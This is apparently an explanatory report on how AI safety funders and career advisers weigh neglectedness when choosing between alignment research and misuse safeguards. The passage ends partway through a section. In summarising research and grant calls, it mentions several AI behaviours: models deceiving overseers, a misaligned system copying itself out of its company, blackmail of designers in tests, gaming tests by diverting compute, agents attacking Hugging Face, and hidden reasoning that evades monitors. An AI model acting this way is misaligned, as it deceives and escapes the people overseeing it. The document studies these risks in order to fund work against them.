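# How AI Safety Funders and Career Advisers Use Neglectedness to Choose Between Alignment and Misuse

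## What neglectedness means and how it is applied to AI risk

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Charitable foundations and individual donors fund part of it, and careers advisers direct people towards it. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders and advisers have to decide which dangers to prioritise. Much of that choice is between misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage, for example to build a weapon. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend.

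Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Funders and career advisers treat it as a sign of how much one more dollar or worker would achieve. Some of them favour alignment research, which is technical work to prevent, detect or correct misalignment, over misuse safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. They argue that AI companies already have business reasons to stop misuse and will pay for that work themselves.

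### Who the adversary is

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind distinguishes misuse from misalignment. In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker who gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is when the AI itself is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives human overseers convincing answers it knows are wrong.

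Misuse and misalignment are treated separately because they call for different defences. A developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious ones, limiting access to vetted users and guarding the model's trained parameters against theft. To prevent the AI itself from being hostile, the developer tries to train it to have the right aims. Even so, the developer monitors the model and restricts what it can access, as it would with an employee it did not trust.

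Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. A system knowingly causes harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict the harm, even if it cannot put the reason into words. An assistant that agrees with its users because human raters rewarded agreement is misaligned in this sense. An assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, which they treat separately. They also treat structural risks separately. These are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one is at fault.

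Misuse and misalignment can overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. Other cases fit neither definition. If the head of an AI company orders an obedient system to help seize power, nobody has acted against the developer's wishes and the AI has not disobeyed, so a donor with separate budgets for misuse and alignment has no obvious place to put the problem.

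Work on either misalignment or misuse can also affect the other. Monitoring, for example, helps against both. But in *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its users want can also help those who want to cause great harm. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and that good governance and methods for controlling AI systems would reduce the danger. Simple comparisons of the two causes ignore these effects because they treat each dollar as acting on only one problem.

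### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The usual way to compare causes is a three-part test of scale, solvability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy, the large US grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, created the test, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, developed a version with numbers. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, defines scale as the good that would come from solving the whole problem, and solvability as the fraction of the problem that would be solved if direct effort on it doubled. Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour the problem already receives.

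*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates the three as ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. This is true by definition, so a donor learns nothing about the world from it until someone adds a claim about how progress responds to money.

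80,000 Hours claims that returns diminish. People take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, which makes it less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources buys about the same amount of progress. Going from $100 million to $200 million a year would then achieve as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion, at a fifth of the cost. Under that assumption:

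value of an extra dollar ∝ scale × solvability ÷ money already spent

The division follows from assuming that progress grows with the logarithm of spending, which makes the progress from one more dollar inversely proportional to the spending so far.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that misuse and misalignment are equal in scale and solvability, and that the world spends $500 million a year on preventing misuse and $100 million on alignment. An extra dollar for alignment would then do five times as much good as an extra dollar for preventing misuse.

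Now suppose that only $200 million of the misuse money addresses catastrophes, while the rest goes on fraud, abusive images and similar harms. Suppose also that AI companies spend $150 million on alignment that the donor had left out. The result changes with each correction:

| What the donor counts | Misuse | Alignment | Value of an alignment dollar relative to a misuse dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
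| All misuse money, no company alignment money | $500M | $100M | 5 |
| Catastrophic misuse only | $200M | $100M | 2 |
| All misuse money, with company alignment money | $500M | $250M | 2 |
| Both corrections | $200M | $250M | 0.8 |

Either correction alone leaves alignment ahead. Together they put misuse ahead, although nothing in the world has changed except the count.

To keep the corrections consistent, a donor who counts only the money spent on catastrophic misuse must also count only catastrophic harm when judging scale. The table keeps scale equal throughout, which is fair only if catastrophes make up nearly all the harm the donor cares about. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

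Company money raises a similar difficulty. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and allows for other relevant work under solvability. A donor in the example could therefore keep the $100 million figure for neglectedness, but would have to lower the solvability score, because doubling that $100 million would raise total alignment spending by only 40 per cent, from $250 million to $350 million. It would be a mistake to leave the company money out of both factors.

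It is also a large assumption that the two problems are equally solvable. If doubling the money would solve 10 per cent of the misuse problem but only 2 per cent of the alignment problem, alignment's fivefold advantage in the first row disappears.

Even the fivefold figure is small under 80,000 Hours' scoring method. Each factor is scored so that two points represent a tenfold difference, and 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred. A fivefold difference is about 1.4 points, well below that threshold.

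### The industry-coverage argument

The case for alignment that relies on company spending can go by the name of the industry-coverage argument. People who use it seldom write out every step. In full it runs:

1. AI companies bear the costs when people misuse their products, so they will pay to prevent misuse.
2. Companies bear less of the cost of future misalignment, so they will spend too little on preventing it.
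3. Extra money does most good where others pay least.

It follows that donated money and independent researchers should go to alignment.

Evidence that the harm from misuse falls on someone other than the company would undermine the opening premise. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on AI risk, offers the premise some support, since a company that releases risky models may lose its users' trust and its reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a counterexample. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. Attention to misuse also may not lead to more funding. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), almost all the risks that companies disclose are cases of malicious use, yet research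 spending on safeguards for deployed systems has not risen in proportion.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the incentive mathematically. A developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then negotiates access fees with several competing firms that build products on the model and can add their own safety training. In the basic version, the firms bear the cost of accidents, and the developer gains from safety only through the fees. Because the fees return only part of the value of extra safety, the developer may spend too little. Safety in this model includes refusing to help with misconduct, so the result counts against the idea that developers will fully address ordinary misuse. Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks.

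Catastrophic misuse may get the least coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that AI firms particularly neglect catastrophic risks, and describes many of them as startups with enormous losses. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster cannot pay for most of the damage, whether misuse or misalignment caused it. If that is right, neglect depends more on the size of the harm than on its type, and catastrophic misuse could be as underfunded as misalignment.

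The claim about misalignment holds only if the harm falls mainly on outsiders, or arrives so late that companies discount it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models how the costs are divided. An AI agent splits a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the job the test was meant to measure. Diverting capacity reduces the owner's income. It also makes useful AI work scarcer, so firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more. An agent that gives some weight to profit then has less reason to divert.

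But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, and each investor ignores its own contribution to that chance. In Pinter's model, companies take account of misalignment that reduces their own output but disregard much of the danger they create for everyone else. This fits the premise, but it is weak evidence of the shortfall's size. Pinter assumes the link between diversion and the common loss, and gets rough magnitudes by asking AI models for plausible parameter values. The AI models' central answers imply fairly little diversion at present.

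There is some evidence that alignment work is commercially valuable, which counts against the premise. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe it as important commercially as well as for safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, an approach that began as safety research and also made chatbots more helpful. Only one concerned building model organisms of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour for testing safety techniques, and none concerned making untrusted AI systems less dangerous.

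Their count is now old and misses unpublished work, but the uneven coverage it found matters to donors. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep doing too little work in three areas: model organisms, safety in interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. A donor who accepts the industry-coverage argument has reason to fund those areas and much less reason to fund work on better human feedback, though all of it is alignment research.

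Extra money doesn't always do more good in a neglected field, because a problem can lack funding when it is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of global ill health but has few institutes working on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists doubt that they can make headway. If new alignment funding produced little progress year after year, the field's lack of money would be a poor reason to add more.

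### Crowding out and headcounts

The formula above treats other people's spending as fixed, but in practice a donor's grant can change it. Crowding out happens when a donor pays for something that a company would otherwise have paid for, and the company spends its money elsewhere. Donors therefore care about a grant's counterfactual value, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a foundation gives $10 million for a monitoring tool and a company would have spent $8 million on the same tool, the grant adds only $2 million of work, plus any benefit from having the tool sooner.

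If a fraction *c* of each donated dollar displaces company money, the formula becomes:

value of an extra dollar ∝ scale × solvability × (1 − *c*) ÷ money already spent

In the first row of the table, alignment loses its fivefold lead if each dollar donated to alignment displaces 80 cents of company money and donations to misuse work displace none. Under the industry-coverage argument, displacement would instead be heavy in misuse and light in alignment.

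That expectation is now less reliable. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a swarm of its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the attack, and that it is now much less useful to fund work an AI company might produce itself within a couple of months. It also argues that donor-funded work that prevents small failures may displace larger efforts, because visible failures frighten companies and governments into acting. Neither objection applies to ambitious alignment research that companies would not attempt. The post offers a simplified model and no spending data, so the size of either effect is a guess.

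Crowding out is one reason a low headcount does not show that a problem deserves more people. Headcount also leaves out how much harm is at stake and how much progress another worker could make. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, while only tens focus directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. Headcount alone would put concentration of power far ahead of loss of control, but 80,000 Hours ranks the two as nearly tied.

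A problem's neglectedness score can also depend on whether you count staff or spending. A chart in the same guide puts yearly spending on alignment and control at $1 billion. On 80,000 Hours' own scale, 1,000 staff give a problem six points for neglectedness and $1 billion gives it four, so the field looks ten times more crowded by money than by people. 80,000 Hours says to use the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. It also tells readers to ask how likely someone else is to do the work if they don't. For work that an AI company is about to hire for, that may be very likely, even if few people do it today.

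## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for AI safety research and its later grants

Open Philanthropy, whose main source of money is the foundation Good Ventures, began funding AI safety in 2015. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged that philanthropic funding for the field is concentrated in these two organizations. It estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies an AI total of roughly $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's own 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. If the two counts cover similar work, one funder supplied something like a quarter to a third of the money, and work it doesn't fund may find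 no other large donor.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* defines neglectedness by how much attention a cause gets from others, "especially other philanthropists". Company spending matters less under that definition than in the industry-coverage argument, so a problem on which companies spend heavily could still count as neglected if few donors support work on it.

### Misuse and accidents in the early papers

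Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report on whether to enter the field, covers both deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents. The misuse it describes is mostly by governments and other large organisations, which might use AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning. An AI company's wish to avoid scandal offers limited protection against such misuse, since a government may be the customer.

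Open Philanthropy thought that these dangers had received less analysis and debate than loss of control, but might be as important. Dario Amodei, who advised it at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that AI's effect on military strategy and nuclear deterrence might be among the most understudied and serious risks, though also among the hardest to address. So in 2015 neglectedness was, if anything, a reason to choose misuse. The whole field was tiny, though. Two of its leading institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1 million a year, and neither had made misuse a major focus. The report did not settle how the two risks compared in size, or what policy research or advocacy could do about misuse.

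The 2015 report also raised the concern that early grants might achieve little. The largest risks were probably decades away, so other people might do the most important work anyway once the danger was closer and easier to understand. Open Philanthropy decided to guard against the risk of acting too late, partly because a research field takes years to build.

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued for making AI a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and other risks such as unemployment. The accidents he described are close to what people now call misalignment. In these accidents, a capable system pursues a badly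 specified goal, and the harmful behaviour appears only after testing.

Karnofsky was less inclined to work on unemployment, partly because he thought it less neglected, but he did not use neglectedness to rank misuse below accidents. He saw too little technical work on reducing the risks and too few institutions working on strategy and policy, where he was particularly interested in ways to minimise misuse.

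For accidents, he proposed technical research, such as designing a system that will not seize control of its own reward signal, while for misuse he mainly proposed analysis of how governments, companies and researchers should respond as AI advanced. He was more cautious about funding that analysis because people with grants to discuss misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might lead to harmful regulation before anyone understood the problem. This reason for caution does not depend on how much other funders spend on misuse.

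He also thought that technical work on accidents would indirectly help with misuse. Researchers disagreed widely about how serious accidents were. If some of them found promising ways to prevent accidents, attention could shift to misuse. Work on accidents would be extremely valuable if they proved hard to prevent.

In 2016, Karnofsky conceded that several well-funded AI labs wanted to reduce the risks and might pursue essentially every relevant angle, which would make his own plans unnecessary. The industry-coverage argument limits that worry to misuse, but he applied it to the whole field, including alignment.

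Misuse still looked like the less fashionable topic. In his 2017 talk *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, then Open Philanthropy's AI programme officer, began with how powerful actors might use AI. He did so because effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited resources, had historically emphasised this less.

Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) records a conversation with one of its advisers about whether some computer security research attracts little investment because it is not yet important, but could become important once AI is far more capable. This is one early sign of Open Philanthropy looking for work that near-term demand would not pay for. The industry-coverage argument also relies on delay, but here the delay is a reason to fund research that could protect AI systems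 from attackers.

### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited researchers to apply for about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for access to commercial models, a single project, a new academic lab or a new research organisation. The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas for which it would set a high bar.

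Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the call, both about misalignment. The first was that AI systems might soon be able to do most of the work of office professionals, and that some might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. The second was that methods that keep such systems safe might fail on far more capable ones, which could deceive their overseers or collude with each other. Open Philanthropy said that advanced AI posed other risks and that it was especially interested in misalignment, but it did not compare misalignment with misuse.

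Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, describes each area at length. The descriptions allow a rough sorting by the harm that each area addresses, with the funder's stars and daggers kept:

| Harm addressed | Research areas |
|---|---|
| Misalignment (9 areas) | Models that pretend to be aligned during training\*; reasoning hidden in a model's written working\*; estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour\*; what drives models' choices; whether models can hide dangerous behaviour; models that fool human raters; moving more reasoning into readable text; how training shapes what models learn; new approaches to aligning superintelligence† |
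| Misalignment and deliberate human attacks (7 areas) | Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment\*; control evaluations\*; backdoors\*; alternatives to adversarial training\*; practical uses of access to a model's internals\*; monitoring a model's internal activity; robust unlearning |
| No single threat (5 areas) | Finding the concepts a model represents internally; small models for studying large ones; benchmarks for interpretability; more transparent model designs†; clearer thinking about risks from powerful AI† |

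No area deals with misuse alone, and the boundaries are loose. For example, the area on what drives models' choices includes the question of why some harmful requests get past a model more easily than others. Five of the eight favourites are in the middle row, so much of the work Open Philanthropy most wanted could also help against misuse. Within those areas, however, it often said it preferred work on misalignment.

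A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers had shown that users could jailbreak AI agents, and that models sometimes misbehaved when no one had asked them to. Open Philanthropy said it was "more interested in safety" (violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them) than in security (whether an attacker can cause them). It still welcomed harder tests of whether attackers could get an agent to carry out harmful tasks.

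Open Philanthropy was interested in deliberate jailbreaks partly because of what they reveal about training. If a developer has tried to stop a model from helping with bombs and a clever prompt still gets competent help, the failure suggests that the developer's methods for giving a model rules are weak. The same methods are supposed to keep a future system from sabotaging its overseers. A grant for such an experiment therefore pays for evidence on misuse even when the funder's main concern is alignment.

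In a control evaluation, one team decides how an untrustworthy AI will behave and tries to make it cause harm without getting caught. A second team tries to get useful work from the AI while detecting or blocking the sabotage. The AI might be untrustworthy because of malicious instructions planted in its input, tampered training data or misalignment that arose on its own. Open Philanthropy was most interested in the last case, so the attacking team usually has to complete an act of sabotage before anyone catches it. This makes the defenders' job much easier than preventing jailbreaks, so a method that passes the test may fail against a hostile user.

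Robust unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it, is the research area in the call that most clearly addresses misuse. A developer might remove what a model knows about virology, for instance, to keep it from helping more people build biological weapons. Open Philanthropy required a severe test in which attackers receive the model's trained parameters and some of the facts the developer tried to remove, then try to recover other removed facts by any means. If they succeed, the knowledge was still in the model. Existing methods failed this kind of test badly.

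Open Philanthropy chose that standard because thieves might steal the model, and the company's monitoring and account bans would then be useless. The same protection would matter for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because a company's ordinary misuse safeguards stop working in these cases, unlearning is a plausible use of donated money even for someone who expects companies to police their own services. But Open Philanthropy did not give unlearning a star, and it also had misalignment in mind. A developer could use unlearning to remove what a model knows about how companies monitor their systems, which would make the monitoring harder for the model to evade.

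### Whether the call relies on company incentives

Neither the call nor the guide excludes misuse on the ground that companies will pay to prevent it, though the guide applies similar reasoning to two narrow technical questions. In the area on moving reasoning into readable text, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals that go beyond what "commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". In the area on jailbreaks, it excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected them to become rarer as developers made their models more capable.

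Open Philanthropy also used neglectedness to compare topics within alignment. It limited one research area to encoded reasoning, in which a model's innocent-looking text contains hidden reasoning that the model needs for a task. It thought that most research on the honesty of models' written reasoning had neglected this problem, and that the problem was both riskier and easier to mitigate than the alternatives. These reasons cover neglectedness, importance and tractability, the three parts of the usual test for comparing causes.

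Neglectedness alone can count for little, as the area on new approaches to aligning superintelligence shows. Open Philanthropy said that people had put little effort into the problem relative to its importance, yet it marked the area with a dagger, which set a higher bar for proposals than in several busier areas. Earlier work had failed to make clear progress, and Open Philanthropy's staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

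So Open Philanthropy selected research for the call by the threat it addresses, how tractable it looks and what the evaluators know. It said that the list leaned towards areas familiar to its grant evaluators and was not meant as an objective ranking. Misuse may also have a small place in the call because of how the funder divides its work. Karnofsky had paired technical research with accidents and policy analysis with misuse, and Open Philanthropy sent applicants whose projects did not fit to separate calls on AI governance and on capability evaluations. These reasons are enough to explain the choice of research, and the industry-coverage argument does not appear in the documents, although someone who believed it might have written a very similar call.

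### What the 2024 grants paid for

A year earlier, by contrast, most of the funder's technical grant money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave. With two months of 2024 left, its public database showed about $28 million in technical safety grants for the year, of which about 68 per cent, or $19 million, was for this work. Excluding evaluations, technical safety funding had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

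These figures come from an outside reader who spent a few hours sorting the grants by hand, mostly from their titles, and who expected some errors. A staff member at the funder agreed with most of the analysis but pointed out that some approved grants had not yet appeared in the database and that many grants for training new researchers were listed under another programme. Coefficient Giving's later figure of $168 million for 2024 is six times as large, but it covers the whole year and also includes security and field-building.

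The sorting does not show how much of the $19 million paid for tests of abilities that someone could misuse, and the amount could be much less than the total. Open Philanthropy cites two such tests among its past grants. Cybench, by Percy Liang at Stanford University, measures the cybersecurity skills of AI models, and LAB-Bench helps evaluators check for biological risks before a model's release. But hacking skill would help a misaligned system as well as a criminal, so even these grants are hard to assign to a single risk.

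Paying for such tests fits poorly with a simple version of the industry-coverage argument, since a funder who trusted companies to handle misuse would have less reason to measure it. A more careful version could allow for the tests, because companies may have good reasons to prevent misuse but little reason to help outsiders check their work. In discussing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Open Philanthropy similarly said that companies often have little commercial incentive to produce reliable public data about frontier models. The staff member who replied to the analysis offered another defence of evaluations, which applies to both risks: evidence of what models can do may persuade people to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones.

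The small amount of other technical work is also weak evidence of what the funder thought important. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, said that a shortage of grantmakers, caused partly by the difficulty of hiring technical ones, had held back spending for a year or two. When his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. He was setting up a new team and expected to publish an open call within months.

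### More money, and the case for more donors

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy argued that other donors should enter the field. It said it could typically recommend grants to them two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spent on AI safety. It did not publish a calculation, so the multiple is best treated as the judgement of a well-informed party that advises such donors.

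Open Philanthropy's reasons for welcoming other donors have little to do with choosing between misuse and alignment. Good Ventures does not support some promising projects, including those of some conservative policy groups. Many organisations, especially in policy, want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. New donors might also notice what Open Philanthropy had missed. It admitted that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that work.

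Open Philanthropy cited both misuse and misalignment to show that the field needed more money. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5 model as "High" risk for biological and chemical misuse. Experts and forecasters in one survey had estimated that AI matching top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Putting the two misuse examples first suggests that Open Philanthropy did not think companies already had misuse under control.

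Coefficient Giving's spending has since grown quickly. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, twice the 2024 figure, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants, which it counts separately, have also grown.

Emily Oehlsen, its president, gave two main reasons for the increase. She now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. She also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be large enough to use their money well. She described the goal as progress on the "most important and neglected problems", but did not say whether misuse is more neglected than misalignment.

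The largest grants she named favour alignment and control:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical research, including on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Public data and benchmarks on AI progress, and work on the economics of AI |
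| An institute under Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

The Resolution grant is the largest that Coefficient Giving has made in AI safety. None of the four grants is mainly for preventing misuse. But Oehlsen picked them as examples, and they total $308 million, some of it spread over several years, compared with more than $1 billion in expected commitments for 2026 alone. The published totals do not divide the money by risk. One could reasonably infer that Coefficient Giving's largest single grants go to alignment, but not that it spends little on misuse.

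Staff time remains the main limit on what Coefficient Giving can do. Under a faster process, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Tsimerman grant took 12 days from the first conversation. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for a time.

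This changes how neglectedness applies inside the organisation. The formula for the value of an extra dollar assumes that money is scarce. When money is available but staff lack the time to investigate proposals, the better measure is how much good an hour of a grantmaker's time can do. A large grant to an established team then has an advantage over a dozen small ones, whichever risk they address, because it moves far more money for each hour of investigation. Staff who know alignment research well can also assess an alignment proposal faster than one on an unfamiliar kind of misuse. A misuse project could go unfunded for either reason, even if nobody had decided that companies would pay for it.

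### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* responds to the shortage of good projects by calling for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It uses talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The call cites "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance, but AI until recently had no equivalent. Coefficient Giving wants founders who will pursue social good that markets will not provide by themselves.

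That is close to the general principle behind the industry-coverage argument, but Coefficient Giving does not use it to choose alignment over misuse. An accident investigator for AI would have to investigate harm from both hostile users and misaligned systems.

"No one owns" is better understood as a claim about responsibility than as a claim that nobody is working on a problem. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, the list of ideas for founders, says that people may already be working on an idea and that existing teams can apply. Many people may study a danger while no institution has the job of dealing with it, and a count of staff or spending would not show that gap.

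In an earlier appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a member of the funder's staff writing as lukeprog (2025) said that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because of a lack of promising applications. His examples were policy work in countries that other groups had overlooked, better specifications of how models should behave, and information security for AI. Companies already have strong reasons to protect their models from thieves, who could run a stolen copy without any of the developer's misuse safeguards. Coefficient Giving still wanted new security projects, which suggests that it does not consider a company's incentive to solve a problem enough reason for donors to stay away.

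## Other AI safety funders and the advice written for them

Because Coefficient Giving supplies so much AI safety money, smaller funders often look for projects that the largest donors miss. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them, recommends projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. It thinks money that fills these gaps can be several times more valuable than money from existing donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page describes recipients who work on research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy, but does not group them by the risk they address. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a public fund that is now closing, gave more than $3.5 million to work on AI and other extreme risks.

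The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 until 2026, filled a gap in grant size by backing individuals, new organisations and speculative projects. *Closing the LTFF*, by the fund's outgoing lead, says that few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, whereas several funders now run large programmes. The main reasons it gives for the closure, though, are that the managers had other work they thought more valuable and that some of the grants the lead most wanted to make carried legal risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

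EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of that centre, has opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund focuses on technical safety and AI governance, with grants typically below $150,000, and supports biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those two fields and has little expertise in them. The fund would therefore turn down a project to prevent deliberate outbreaks that didn't involve AI, regardless of how much AI companies spent on preventing misuse.

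EA Funds also argues that AI safety will soon be short of organisations rather than money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. New groups need time to hire and learn, so EA Funds wants to start them before the money arrives. If EA Funds is right, today's spending is a poor guide to which problem will be neglected in two years.

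The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors. It aims to act quickly in governance, technical alignment and evaluations, according to *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, a page on the charitable funding website Manifund. *JueYan Zhang*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of the fund's manager, dates the fund to September 2023. Open Philanthropy was glad to see this smaller fund paying for technical safety work while Open Philanthropy itself was slow to do so.

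### How one donor's evaluators divide the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn sets out his priorities, and panels of evaluators recommend grants. SFF's Freedom Track panel looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. A company's wish to protect its reputation does little to prevent this, since the company may be the one gaining power.

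The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a process in which each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with additional money. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator, and software combines both sets of estimates. This allows for diminishing returns for each organisation without anyone having to decide whether alignment as a whole is more neglected than misuse.

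The results depend heavily on who sits on the panels, and a different panel could easily have produced a different balance between risks. The three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $1.561 million of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the six Main Track evaluators for only $46,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences, the Main Track accounted for $1.423 million of the $1.5 million recommended.

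Up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same process. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. When several donors on the platform want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This discourages donors from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay.

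The latest published figures give a sense of each funder's size:

| Funder | Money | Example of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds: LTFF and its successor | LTFF: just under $35 million in more than 820 grants since 2017. Transformative AI Fund: about $1 million to start | The LTFF's seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, meant to let it support early projects at once |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.92 million expected from the 2025 round; an estimated $20 million to $40 million for 2026 | $1.5 million for SecureDNA |
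| Longview Philanthropy: Frontier AI Fund | $20 million raised and $11.1 million paid to 18 organisations, December 2024 to September 2025 | None named; Longview sends its private funds' reports only to donors |
| Manifund: AISTOF | More than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants | $13,000 from its manager to help a US doctoral student take a temporary post at the UK's science and technology department |

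SecureDNA's grant was among the largest in SFF's 2025 round, and it pays for protection against misuse at a point that AI companies do not control. That grant and a separate $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made up about 7 per cent of the money recommended. In describing their priorities, none of these funders cites company spending as a reason not to fund work on misuse.

Companies and donors sometimes pay for the same research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. One of the fund's aims is to enable independent tests of AI systems. The companies' contributions show some willingness to pay for outside safety research, but the fund is much smaller than Tallinn's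 2025 round.

### The ratio test

Guest and colleagues wrote *Safeguarding the safeguards* in December 2023 for foundations, governments and international organisations. They use company incentives to decide where donated money should go, but they divide the work between companies and donors differently from the industry-coverage argument.

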